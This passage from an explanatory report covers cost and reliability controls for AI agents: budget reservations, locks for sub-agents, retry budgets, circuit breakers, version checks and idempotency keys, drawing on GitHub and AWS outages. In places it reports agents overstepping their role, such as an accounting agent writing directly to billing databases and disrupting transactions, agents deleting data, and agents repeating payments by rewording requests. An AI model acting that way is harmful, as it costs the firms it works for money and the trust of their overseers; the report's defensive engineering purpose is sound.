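| Provider's cap on the account | When the provider's own count reaches the cap | It may act late, and it may stop every bot on the account |

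Firms should set alerts on the number of calls or tokens, which they can see much sooner than the bill. On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, a call to a model appears in a log within minutes, but its cost reaches the billing data a day later, according to InfoQ (2026). A loop at the accounting agent's pace could cost about $1.2 million in that day.

Mandiant's March 2026 edition of *AI risk and resilience* recommends alerts for sudden spikes in the ratio of input to output tokens. Mandiant presents such a spike as a possible sign of an attack, but an agent in a loop could also cause one, because it sends a growing history with each call and receives short replies.

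Companies have little time to respond when thieves steal their access to AI models. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a criminal who used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, or about $2,000 a minute. One group first tested its stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. A rate limit can help but may still allow a large burst. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the limit slowed the traffic.

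Software that adds up the cost after each call and blocks the next one once the budget is spent works much faster than a billing alert, but it still lets through the call that breaks the budget. Khan gave a looping agent a budget of two cents and ran it 30 times with each of five existing tools. Two of the tools counted money after each call, and the other three limited the number of steps or turns. The agent overspent in every run with all five tools, but never with Khan's own program, which reserved the money before each call.

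The result is less damning than it sounds for the two tools that count money, because Khan recorded any overspending, however small, and one call makes up a large share of a two-cent budget. A firm with a $100 budget could tolerate one extra call at $3.33, if the agent makes one call at a time. Limits on the number of steps control spending less well, because the cost of a step varies. In a related test with a budget of about half a cent, the worst overshoot under a step limit was 1,395 per cent of the budget.

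A faulty program at the firm cannot bypass a provider's cap. Khan recommends such caps for firms that use one provider, and considers AWS's automatic budget actions, which can cut off access once spending crosses a threshold, stronger than anything the firm could run itself. But a practitioner cited by InfoQ points out that these actions depend on how often AWS refreshes its budget data, so a thief with a stolen key could spend for hours, long enough to run up a $14,000 bill. A cap that cannot be bypassed may still act late, so a firm needs to find out how long its provider takes to enforce the cap before relying on it.

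An account cap also applies to every agent on the account. If the refund agent shares an account with the agent that answers customers, a loop in either agent can use up the money for both. Forcepoint recommends separate budgets for each API key, user and team, and these limit the damage better. But Khan notes that AWS's actions can't set a budget for each agent within a session or a total across several providers. A firm that wants either limit has to track the spending itself.

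### Reserving money before a call

A reservation works like the hold that a hotel places on a guest's card. The program sets aside the most that a call could cost, and returns what the call did not use:

1. Estimate the maximum cost of the call, from the length of the text it will send and the longest answer it will accept.
2. Reserve that amount by checking the remaining budget and subtracting the estimate in a single step. If the budget is too small, refuse the call.
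3. Call the provider, with a limit on the length of the answer.
4. Settle by reading the actual cost from the provider's reply.
5. Release the difference back into the budget.

Suppose an agent has $10 for a task and its next call could cost up to $2. The program reserves $2, which leaves $8. The call actually costs $0.80, so the program releases $1.20 and the agent has $9.20 left. If the agent had started with only $1.50, the program would have blocked the call, even though it would have cost only $0.80.

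If *cᵢ* is the actual cost of call *i*, *rᵢ* the amount reserved for it and *B* the budget, the method keeps spending within the budget because:

sum of all *cᵢ* ≤ sum of all *rᵢ* ≤ *B*

Here *rᵢ* is the amount still set aside for a call after any release. The second inequality holds because the program refuses calls that would exceed the budget. The first holds only if no call costs more than its estimate, which requires an accurate price list, a provider that enforces the limit on the answer, and accurate usage reports. Models that reason before answering often break this condition. Khan warns that providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the answer limit doesn't cover, and that early estimates for such models have been wrong by a factor of ten. He advises using the provider's limit on reasoning as the main control for these models and reservations as a second.

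A call may also end without a reply, which leaves its cost unknown. Khan's program does not release the money set aside for a failed call, so any resulting error in the budget overstates spending. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, applies similar caution to repeating the call. His system, a layer of software that controls what agents may do, records an intended call and reserves the budget before sending it. If the system crashes before a result arrives, it marks the outcome as unknown and does not blindly repeat the call after restarting. It may request a receipt if the provider supports this. After the lost kettle confirmation, the system would use such a request to check whether the first $24 had been paid before sending another.

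### Several sub-agents with one budget

Agents often divide a task among sub-agents that work at the same time. Suppose five sub-agents share a budget of $10. Each reads a balance of $10 and starts a call that costs $8. None has recorded its spending when the others check, so all five calls go ahead and cost $40 in total. Programmers call this a race, because the result depends on which step finishes first.

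A lock fixes this by letting only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and subtract its reservation. The first sub-agent reserves $8, and the other four then see only $2 left and have to wait or give up. The lock must hold from the check through the subtraction, but it needn't last for the whole call, so sub-agents whose reservations all fit can still work in parallel.

Khan reproduced the race with three sub-agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, and the program's estimate was 31 thousandths. He ran each version 30 times.

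| Version | Budget | Sub-agents that ran | Units spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget divided in advance | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget divided in advance | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Khan turned off the random variation in the model's answers, so all thirty runs followed almost the same course and provide little more evidence than one. He presents the test as a demonstration of the mechanism, not as a measurement of how often the fault occurs. The unlocked counter overspends only when the calls together cost more than the budget. With a budget of 100 units it would have looked safe, so a developer might not discover the fault until a busy day.

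To divide a budget among sub-agents, Khan used the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects code that gives two of them the same money. A correctly locked counter in Python controls spending just as well, but if the programmer forgets the lock, the program still runs and overspends. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter did the same job as the Rust tool. Most of the incidents in Khan's catalog come from Python frameworks, whose users would have to rely on the lock. A lock inside one program also can't coordinate agents on several servers, which need a shared service to track the remaining budget.

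### The cost of reserving too much

The locked version in Khan's test stayed within its budget of 60 units but refused a call it could have covered. Two calls at 23 units each would have cost 46, but the program reserved 31 for each, and two reservations come to 62. If the second sub-agent had waited for the first call to settle, 37 units would have been left, enough for its reservation. Queuing calls instead of refusing them immediately can therefore allow some of them to run.

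Larger estimates reserve more money that goes unused. Khan's default method estimates a text's length from its bytes, though a token usually contains several, and then adds a safety margin. Over 5,190 calls, it reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5 times. A version that adjusts its estimates as it goes lowered the median to 2.1. Counting the exact tokens before each call reduced the reservation to about the actual cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. That delay hardly matters for an overnight reconciliation, but a customer waiting in a chat would notice it if the agent needed ten calls.

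Khan also tried the method with a working agent framework, on 40 tasks with a budget of five cents. It completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents and refused the other 18. The average completed task cost less than a fifth of a cent, so the remaining money could have paid for about five more. But the program reserved about one cent for each task, 5.64 times the actual cost, and it had slightly less than that left.

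The excess reserved for a call is returned when the call settles, so over-reserving mainly limits how many calls can run at once. If a retailer has a $100 budget and each call costs 20 cents, 500 calls could in principle run at once. If the program reserved 6.2 times the actual cost, it would allow only 80. Raising the budget to $620 would restore the 500, but would also let a runaway agent spend up to $620. A retailer with heavy traffic would do better to improve the estimate than to raise the cap.

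### What a spending cap does not limit

A cap on spending for model calls limits the provider's bill but not the losses those calls can cause. If each refund costs five cents in model calls, a daily cap of $10 still allows 200 refunds. At $24 each, the agent could wrongly pay out $4,800. If it mistakenly refunded $2,400 each time, it could pay out $480,000. Only separate caps on the value of refunds would limit those losses.

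The accounting agent also disrupted live transactions, and its $50,000 bill doesn't include that damage. Churchill reports that the agent could write directly to the firm's billing databases, and he blames that access for the disruption. A lower spending cap would have given it less time to interfere, but a single bad write can disrupt transactions. He would let such an agent propose corrections and have a person or a second check apply them.

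Overspending may also be one of the less common ways agents cause harm. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, an analysis by a security vendor, counts 137 incidents in which agents did real damage. Its chart attributes 69 to deleted data or code and 10 to financial harm, while its text gives 65 and 19. Deletions far outnumber financial losses on either count, though a vendor's collection of incidents is no more representative than Khan's. Deleting a database may take only one cheap call.

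A cap can itself cause a fault if it stops an agent mid-task. In Khan's catalog, a maintainer of OpenAI's agent software admits that it had no good way to wind down an agent that reached its turn limit. If the refund agent reaches its spending limit after paying the customer but before marking the order as refunded, the claim will still look unpaid to the next bot that reads the order.

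## Services overloaded by fast callers

A spending cap limits a retailer's bill for its own agent, but it does not prevent the agent from overloading the services it calls. Each service can handle a limited number of calls per second. When bots send more, the calls queue, the bots time out and call again, and these retries can keep the service overloaded for hours after the original rush ends.

### Waiting times near capacity

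Suppose a refund service can handle 100 calls a second and receives 80. It has capacity to spare, but calls don't arrive evenly, so some have to wait for those ahead of them. The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average time from a call's arrival to its completion:

average time in the system = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

| Arrivals per second | Average time in the system | Average number of calls in the system |
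|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 seconds | 1 |
| 80 | 0.05 seconds | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 seconds | 19 |
| 99 | 1 second | 99 |

The last column is the arrival rate times the average time. The average time quadruples when the arrival rate rises from 80 to 95 calls a second, and increases another fivefold when the rate reaches 99. A service that copes well at 95 per cent of its capacity can therefore slow down badly when a few more bots connect.

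The model assumes a single server, an unlimited queue, handling times that vary at random, and callers that act independently. Bots often don't act independently. If a hundred of them start work on the hour, their calls arrive together and wait longer than the formula predicts.

The formula doesn't apply above capacity, because the queue keeps growing. At 120 calls a second, the refund service falls behind by 20 calls every second. After a minute, 1,200 calls are waiting, and a new one will wait 12 seconds. If arrivals then drop back to 80 a second, the service needs another minute to clear the queue.

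### How retries multiply

That recovery depends on callers waiting. Most programs give up after a set time, the timeout, and many then retry. If the timeout is five seconds and the queue is 12 seconds long, callers will have abandoned each call by the time the service reaches it. The service usually does the work anyway, since nothing has removed the call from the queue, and the retry has by then joined the end of the queue. If the call issues a refund, the customer may receive it twice, once from the abandoned call and again from the retry.

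Retries multiply when one service calls another. Suppose the refund bot calls the refund service, which calls the payment service, which reads a database. Each of the three callers makes up to four attempts before it reports a failure. If the database refuses everything, the payment service tries it four times for each call it receives. The refund service calls the payment service four times, and the bot calls the refund service four times:

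4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to the database for one refund

At 64 calls per refund, ten refunds a second could send a database 640 calls a second instead of the usual ten. An agent can add another layer of retries, because its model may restart the task after a reported failure. Four attempts at the task would raise the calls per refund from 64 to 256.

These are worst cases, since a caller stops as soon as one attempt succeeds. Engineers may miss the problem in testing because nearly every call succeeds the first time. If only the payment service retried, the database would receive at most four calls per refund.

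### Overload that outlasts its cause

A metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after its trigger is gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes the pattern using simplified versions of failures at Facebook, and distinguishes three states. A *stable* system has a low enough load to recover from a temporary overload by itself. A *vulnerable* system can handle its normal load, but a temporary overload can push it into the *metastable failure* state, where it completes very little useful work and stays that way.

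Charapko (2024), a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, describes a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second, normally receives 750, and is stable only below 500. Those numbers would fit a service that receives two calls for every request while it is failing. The normal 750 requests then become 1,500 calls, so the service stays over capacity even after a spike in traffic has passed. Its operators must turn away at least a third of the normal traffic for it to recover.

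Companies run services in the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, a store of recent answers, that handles 90 per cent of requests, so the service can now handle 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer.

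Making the queue longer can also turn a brief overload into a lasting one. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulated a server that could handle ten requests a second and normally received five. The client waited five seconds for an answer and retried up to five times. The load rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned to five. With room for 150 requests in the queue, the server was still stuck when the simulation ended 30 minutes later, but it recovered when the queue had room for only 35.

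The timeout explains the difference. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so the client has already abandoned the requests the server is working on. With retries, five new requests a second can then produce up to 30 calls. A full queue of 35 takes only 3.5 seconds to clear, so every request that enters it gets an answer in time. Isaacs and colleagues, several of them at AWS, reproduced the stuck case on Amazon's own infrastructure. Retries made up a 20 per cent higher share of requests there than in the simulation, so the simulation predicted whether the server would get stuck more reliably than how much extra load it would face.

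Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for the pattern and studied 22 failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and operators shed load, for example by refusing requests, in over 55 per cent. The failures most often lasted four to ten hours. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade fitted the pattern. Because the researchers were looking for this kind of failure and had to use their judgment where reports were vague, the figures describe such failures but don't show how common they are among all outages. Brooker (2021), an Amazon engineer, welcomed the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated the novelty of the idea, because people in control systems, health care and operations research already knew of similar problems.

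An outage at GitHub on 17 August 2026 shows how much load a retry loop can add. According to GitHub's incident report (2026), traffic reached a new peak, a component failed to scale up, and the machines that distribute traffic in one data centre became saturated. Slow replies from an internal service then triggered a hidden retry bug in VS Code, a widely used code editor. Requests to the service that authorizes users of Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, rose from the usual 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000. Engineers reduced retries, blocked incoming requests, and then readmitted traffic gradually. Most of GitHub had recovered by 16:36 UTC, but the authorization service did not fully recover until 21:02. The retries delayed recovery as in the metastable failures that Bronson and colleagues describe, though GitHub does not use that term.

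### Rate limits and limits on simultaneous calls

Services often enforce a rate limit with a token bucket. The tokens here are permits to make a call, not fragments of text. The bucket holds at most *b* permits and gains *r* new ones each second until it is full. Each call uses one permit, and when the bucket is empty, the service refuses the call or makes it wait. In any period of *t* seconds, a caller can therefore make at most:

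*b* + *rt* calls

With *b* = 20 and *r* = 5, an agent can send 20 order-lookup queries at once, 70 in ten seconds, or 320 in a minute, but its long-run average can't exceed five a second.

The bucket limits each caller, but the service must handle all of them together. If 30 agents each make five calls a second, a service that can handle 100 calls a second receives 150, even though every agent stays within its limit. If all 30 begin with full buckets, they can send 600 calls at once, which is six seconds of work. JPMorgan's load grew in a similar way when the number of connected apps doubled. A service therefore also needs a limit on its total traffic and a rule for which callers to refuse first.

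Callers can also deliberately spread their traffic across many addresses. On 27 April 2026, GitHub's search service received automated requests from more than 600,000 internet addresses. GitHub's availability report for April 2026 says that this traffic copied data from the site and was designed to avoid the public rate limits. Even one request a minute from each address would have come to 10,000 a second. In the worst period, up to 65 per cent of some types of search failed or timed out.

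Counting calls also doesn't measure how much work each one causes. Vladimir Fedorov, GitHub's chief technology officer, explains in *An update on GitHub availability* (2026) that one pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, can involve file storage, permission checks, search, notifications and several databases. When an agent opens one, it may be counted as a single call but cause work in all of these systems.

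A limit on simultaneous calls adjusts for the work each call requires, because a slow call counts against the limit for longer. A service that allows ten calls at once can accept up to 100 a second if each takes a tenth of a second. If the calls slow to a second each, it accepts only ten a second, without anyone changing the setting. The limit is harder to apply when an agent splits a task among 20 sub-agents. If they share one limit of ten, half of them must wait and may time out. If each has its own limit of ten, together they can make 200 calls at once.

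### Controls on retries

Programs usually wait longer after each failed attempt, a practice called backoff, and add a random amount, called jitter, to keep callers from returning together. *HIVEMIND*, by Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), describes a scheduler for agents that share an API. For attempt *k* it uses this wait, up to a fixed maximum:

wait = base × 2ᵏ + a random time between zero and the base

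With a base of one second, the waits grow to about 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, but the random part never exceeds one second. If 500 agents fail at the same moment, they will all retry within the same second, even after a 16-second wait. That is five times as many requests as the refund service can handle. If each agent instead waited a random time between zero and 16 seconds, about 31 would retry each second. HiveMind avoids this problem by sending all retries through one gate, but a firm that copied the formula into separate bots would not have that protection.

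Backoff software also has to recognize when a request has been refused. On 5 May 2026, GitHub was adding machines to run customers' automated jobs when it hit one of its own internal rate limits. The backoff software did not handle the response code it received, so it never slowed down. About 13.5 per cent of jobs that requested a standard machine failed, according to GitHub's availability report for May 2026.

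Backoff spreads retries over time but does not necessarily reduce their number. A retry budget limits the number by allowing retries only up to a share of ordinary calls, say 10 per cent. A service that makes 100 calls a second can then send at most 110, instead of the 400 it would send if every call took four attempts. If three layers of services each retry, the budget limits the multiplier to 1.1³, or about 1.33, instead of 4³, or 64. Fedorov announced in *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) that GitHub was applying retry limits, retry budgets and variable timeouts to calls between its services. Agents weaken a retry budget because it counts only calls that the software recognizes as retries. When an agent rewrites a failed query and sends it again, the query looks like a new call.

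### Circuit breakers and priority

A circuit breaker stops all calls to a failing service. With HiveMind's default settings, the breaker opens when at least half of the last 20 requests have failed. It then rejects every request immediately for ten seconds. After that, it lets one test request through. If that request succeeds, normal traffic resumes; otherwise, the breaker opens again.

On 26 August 2026, a burst of events overloaded a GitHub database that was already near its limit. GitHub had no automatic breaker for this case, so engineers throttled the incoming work by hand. According to GitHub's availability report for August 2026, they first set the throttle slightly too high to protect the database. GitHub has since planned an automatic breaker that responds to early signs of database stress.

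An open circuit breaker rejects calls within milliseconds, so an agent that retries after errors can use up its attempts faster than if it had waited for timeouts. HiveMind sends a suggested waiting time with the rejection, but this helps only if the program running the agent waits that long. This kind of breaker also reacts only to failed calls, so a bot that pays thousands of wrong refunds without a technical error will never trigger it.

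A service that can't accept every request can put essential traffic first. A retailer might let payment confirmations through and delay an agent's searches of old orders. HiveMind sorts tasks by priority level, then by expected cost (lowest first), and then by age. Users must set the priority when they submit a task, and the scheduler cannot yet raise it for an agent that has nearly finished. If a firm gives all of a refund agent's requests the same priority level, its payments will get no priority over its exploratory queries.

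Throttles can also hold back the wrong work. On 7 May, a large migration at GitHub left some copies of a database behind the original. A safeguard then slowed writes, even though the lagging copies were not serving users. This delayed the background work that starts Copilot's agents, and the number of agent code review sessions fell by about half.

### Limits that block useful work

On February 10, 2026, about half of the people using one AI model in VS Code saw their agents fail partway through a conversation, according to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026). GitHub had set its limits too low for the model's demand, and engineers fixed the problem by adjusting them.

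A larger disruption occurred on 9 April, after a software update had tripled or quadrupled requests to an internal service. A bug then applied one customer's rate limit to all customers, which delayed about 84 per cent of new agent sessions. Some users waited 54 minutes instead of the usual 15–40 seconds. In a second incident that day, another bug kept enforcing a limit after it had expired. Rate limits also slowed GitHub's recovery from an outage on 6 August, because engineers had to raise them before the system could clear a backlog.

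A strict limit can also lead to more calls, because agents that are refused still have work to do and may try again. If ten agents hit a limit at the same time and each retries after the same interval, they may all hit it again.

### The HiveMind experiment

Agyemang and colleagues built HiveMind after an incident on 15 April 2026, when they started 11 copies of Claude Code with one shared access key. Three copies stopped after using about 45,000 tokens each, two because they lost their connections and one because it received a server error. The researchers say that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures, but they do not report trying it.

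HiveMind sits between the agents and the model provider, so the agents need no changes. It limits simultaneous calls, tracks the provider's rate limits, reduces traffic when replies slow down or fail, caps each agent's token use, and queues tasks by priority. It also retries failed calls without passing the error to the agent.

The researchers tested HiveMind on a simulated API, running seven scenarios with and without it. Simulated agents made a series of calls, as in a programming session, and an agent that met an unrecoverable error stopped permanently.

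| Agents | Calls allowed per minute | Injected faults | Failed without HiveMind | Failed with HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | None | 100% | 0% |
| 11 | 60 | 13% of calls | 73% | 18% |
| 20 | 20 | 15% of calls | 100% | 10% |
| 10 | 60 | Slow replies | 100% | 0% |

Agyemang and colleagues repeated the 11-agent scenario with parts of HiveMind switched off to find out which ones mattered. Without retries, seven of the 11 agents failed. With only the limit on simultaneous calls, which the researchers had expected to be enough, nine failed. Switching off only that limit, or only the tracking of rate limits, caused no failures.

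The comparison makes HiveMind look better than it probably is. Without HiveMind, all ten agents failed even when the researchers injected no faults, so evidently a single refusal for exceeding the rate limit could end an agent's work. Many real programs would retry. Agyemang and colleagues argue that agents retrying separately would do so at the same time and hit the limit again, which is plausible, but they did not test agents that retried independently. Their simulation was also harsher than the incident that prompted it, with 73 per cent of agents failing in the 11-agent scenario compared with 27 per cent in the incident.

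The results also vary without an obvious reason. The complete system lost two of 11 agents in the main comparison but none in the later test of its parts. The researchers blame injected errors for the remaining failures in two scenarios, but one agent in ten also failed in two scenarios that had no injected errors. With so few agents, a difference of one or two may be due to chance.

In tests on two real servers running small models locally, all ten agents finished with or without HiveMind because those servers queue calls themselves. These tests therefore do not settle whether HiveMind prevents failures. HiveMind added little delay, less than three milliseconds per request, but the tests did not cover a commercial provider's rate limits. The experiment is better evidence for coordinating retries in one place than for any particular failure rate.

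### Agent traffic at GitHub

GitHub has reported in unusual detail on its growing automated load. Fedorov says agents have been the main driver of growth since December 2025. Between April and August 2026, commits, or saved changes to code, rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion a month. GitHub measured that increase, but neither of Fedorov's posts separates agents' traffic from people's. In its availability report for May, published in June, GitHub was slightly more cautious, attributing the growth "in large part" to development with AI assistance or agents.

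The link between agents and particular outages is weaker. Fedorov attributes the failures of 6 and 17 August to shortages of capacity and says that no change to code or configuration caused them. According to the incident report for 17 August, a faulty scaling policy had also monitored the wrong limits. More traffic exposed the fault, and the editor's retry bug then multiplied requests about tenfold. GitHub does not blame agents for the policy or the bug. On 6 August the overload began when a routine deployment briefly reduced the capacity of a service that was already close to its limit.

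Early explanations can also be wrong. Fedorov first said that a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, had probably caused the search overload of 27 April. In a later report, GitHub described it as scraping, the automated copying of data, but did not say who was responsible or whether language models were involved. On 22 December 2025, a spike in search traffic disrupted visitors who had not signed in. GitHub did not connect this spike to agents either in its availability report for that month.

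GitHub has reasons to attribute an outage to rapid growth, because it sells agents and because growth reflects better on it than poor engineering. The question in the title of The Pragmatic Engineer's industry newsletter *The Pulse* (2026) is why AI load broke GitHub and not other vendors. The newsletter also reports that a bug, not heavy traffic, caused the 23 April incident in which customers' merged changes disappeared from their code.

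GitHub reported nine incidents for May 2026. Customer traffic helped to saturate a component in only one of them, on 4 May, when a database migration overlapped with the weekly traffic peak. The others included faulty configuration data, a number field that had run out of values and a failure at an outside model provider. On 26 May an automated account review wrongly suspended the account GitHub uses to run customers' jobs, and no newly queued job could start for 96 minutes.

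## Late, wrong and repeated data

A bot can lose money even when every service it calls is up and responding quickly, because the data may be bad. A value may be out of date by the time the bot acts on it. A record may arrive twice or contain a wrong value, and some text may come from an outsider trying to mislead the bot.

### Acting on an old reading

A bot reads a value, takes time to decide, and then acts. If the value changes in between, the bot acts on outdated information. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to agents and covers changes made by attackers as well as by ordinary outside processes.

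The risk grows with the length of the gap. If a value changes at random *λ* times a day on average, and *g* is the gap in days, then:

chance that the value has changed = 1 − e^(−*λg*)

Suppose a pricing bot makes 20,000 decisions a day, each using a supplier's cost that changes about once a day. If cost changes reach the bot two seconds late, it uses an old cost about once every two days. If it reads from a database copy that runs ten minutes behind, it uses an old cost about 138 times a day. These figures assume that costs change independently. If the supplier changes its whole price list at noon, nearly all of those 138 decisions fall in the ten minutes after noon.

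Agents take longer than scripts to act on the data they receive because a language model needs time to read and decide. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) puts this delay at seconds, and sometimes longer, for agents that operate a web browser. The page can change during that time, and an outside program has no standard way to freeze it.

### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

Scripts can make the same mistake when something slows them down. On the night of 19 October 2025, an out-of-date check disabled AWS's database service DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how.

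Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its address in DNS, the internet's directory. AWS leaves the directory entries to two kinds of bot. A Planner regularly writes new plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three Enactors, working independently of one another, copy the latest plan into the directory. The failure took four steps:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then began updating a list of addresses. Unusual delays held it up.
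2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address.
3. The first Enactor reached the region's main address and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. It had not repeated its check.
4. The second Enactor ran a clean-up that deletes very old plans. It deleted the plan that the first Enactor had just put into use, and all the machines' addresses disappeared from the main entry.

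From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that used the main address could not open new connections. The deletion also stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. Connections returned between 2:25 and 2:40 a.m. But other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, and customers could not launch new servers normally until 1:50 p.m., 14 hours after the fault began. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that Amazon's video and music streaming failed and that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

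Two sensible precautions combined to cause the outage. The first Enactor checked for old plans only once, at the start of a job that took far longer than usual, so an old plan got through. The clean-up, which was meant to remove unneeded plans, evidently did not test whether an old plan was in use. AWS turned off both kinds of bot worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans.

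### Version checks

The first Enactor would have stopped if it had compared the ages of the two plans again at each address, as part of the write. Databases offer a general form of this check. Each record has a version number that goes up with every change, and a program can ask the database to make a change only if the number is the same as when the program read the record.

Suppose the refund bot reads version 7 of the kettle's return record, which shows no refund. While the bot decides, a clerk refunds the customer by phone, and the record moves to version 8. The bot then asks the database to record a refund only if the return record is still at version 7. The database compares the version numbers and rejects the request. The bot reads the record again, finds the clerk's refund and stops. Without the check, the customer would receive two refunds, totaling $48.

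The database must compare and write in a single step, or the clerk could still change the record between the two. That is harder when the money moves through another company's API. The bot can first mark the return as "refund in progress" if the record is still at version 7, and call the payment service only if that update succeeds. Any other bot or clerk would then see that the return was already claimed. If the bot crashes after claiming it, the customer has to wait until somebody finds out whether the payment went through.

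Version checks also block harmless actions. If the customer corrects her phone number, the version goes up and the database rejects a valid refund. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and Yao, 2026) gives the example of an agent trying to promote a saved copy of data that has passed validation. An audit note and a failed validation both raise the version number, but only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe. A predicate check distinguishes the two by testing the relevant facts at the moment of writing. For the kettle, it would check that nobody has refunded the return and that the customer paid at least $24.

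A predicate check tests only the facts on its list. If the retailer leaves a fraud hold off the list, the refund goes through despite the hold. A version check would have caught any change to the record, including ones the engineers didn't anticipate. A retailer might therefore use version checks for large refunds, where a refusal does little harm compared with a mistake, and predicate checks for records that change constantly.

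Precautions on the agent's side have achieved less. *Mind the Gap* selected the 66 tasks, from an existing set of 97, in which the agent reads something and later relies on it. It then tested rewriting prompts, monitoring the data for changes and merging some checks and actions into single tools. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that these measures together reduced the share of runs with the fault from 12 to 8 per cent. If each task ran once, that is a difference of about three tasks.

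### Records that arrive twice

Many data streams are designed to deliver each record at least once. The program reading the stream confirms each record after handling it, and the stream sends any unconfirmed record again. If the refund bot pays for the kettle and crashes before it confirms the record, it receives the same return again when it restarts. If it instead confirmed each record before paying, a crash between the two steps would leave the customer with no refund.

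Engineers also repeat records deliberately. Streams often keep old records for days so a firm can replay them after a fault. Suppose the retailer loses six hours of entries in its accounts and replays the stream to restore them. If the refund bot is still reading the stream, it processes 5,000 returns again and refunds them all a second time, at a cost of $200,000.

The bot can avoid most duplicates by saving the number of every return it has paid and skipping any number already saved. But it may still crash after paying and before saving the number, then pay the same return again. Only the payment service can catch that repeat, and it needs an idempotency key to do so. This is a label sent with a request so that the service carries it out only once, however often it arrives. The table shows what happens to a $24 refund when its confirmation gets lost.

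| Step | Without a key | With a key |
|---|---|---|
| The bot sends the refund | The service pays $24 | The service pays $24 and saves the result under the key |
| The reply gets lost | The bot doesn't know whether the service paid | The bot doesn't know whether the service paid |
| The bot sends the refund again | The service treats it as new and pays $24 | The service finds the key and returns the saved result |
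| Total paid | $48 | $24 |

Keys protect against repeats only until they expire. Stripe, a payment company, tells callers in its *Advanced error handling* documentation to retry with the same key and details for up to 24 hours, then stop and find out what happened to the original request. After that, Stripe may delete the key, and a repeat would then count as a new request. Checkout.com, another payment company, also keeps keys for 24 hours by default but for only 120 seconds in its test environment, according to *Idempotency* (2024). Chargebee, which sells billing software, recognizes repeats for 30 minutes. If Friday's returns were replayed on Monday, they would fall outside all three companies' time limits and could be processed again.

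### Why an agent can defeat the key

A script sends the same request twice in the same form, but an agent may write the second one differently. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key computed from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and a time interval:

key = hash(agent, action, content, time interval)

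A hash turns its input into a short code, and almost any change to the input gives a different code. If the agent's first request carries the note "kettle returned" and its second "returned kettle, late parcel", and the program computes a new key for the second request, the payment service receives a different key and pays again. The same happens if a retry falls into the next time interval. The paper's method passes one key with every attempt at the same operation, so the program must match differently worded requests for the same refund.

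An agent may also retry a payment with the same idempotency key but a different amount. Stripe returns an error if the details of a repeated request differ from the original. This blocks the second payment, but the agent may respond to the error by creating a new key. Stripe advises using a new key for a corrected operation only after the caller has established the outcome of the original.

It is safer for the retailer's own software to make the key from the warehouse's number for the return and attach it to every refund request for that return, whatever the agent writes. The order number would work less well, because a customer may send back two items from one order on different days.

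*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) measured how often agents repeat an action after losing the confirmation. When told to act exactly once, the strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5 per cent of runs, because they checked the outcome before retrying. Weaker models repeated it in 18 per cent. In a separate comparison, every write accepted a key. With no other change, the agents attached a key in 98 per cent of runs, and duplicates fell from 28 to 4 per cent. In every remaining case of duplication, the agent had sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key on the retry. When software attached the keys automatically, the action was carried out exactly once in 99 per cent of runs.

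These rates apply only to runs with an injected fault, so a retailer would see far fewer duplicates on an ordinary day. But if the payment service paid every refund for an hour and its replies were lost, the retailer would have 833 refunds it couldn't confirm. The agent would pay 150 of them twice at the 18 per cent rate, costing $6,000, and about four at the 0.5 per cent rate.

When the researchers let the connecting software retry by itself, out of the agent's sight, the share of runs that acted exactly once fell from 72 to 50 per cent. HiveMind, the scheduler that hides failed calls from agents, works in a similar way. Repeating a call to a language model is safe and at worst costs a few cents more, but the same approach could duplicate a payment that has no key.

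Checking before a retry is the best option when a service doesn't accept keys, but the first request may still be on its way when the agent looks for the refund and finds nothing. Even a perfect checker that could detect requests in transit reached only 87 per cent in the same study, since no caller can stop a network from delivering a request twice.

### Santander's Christmas payments

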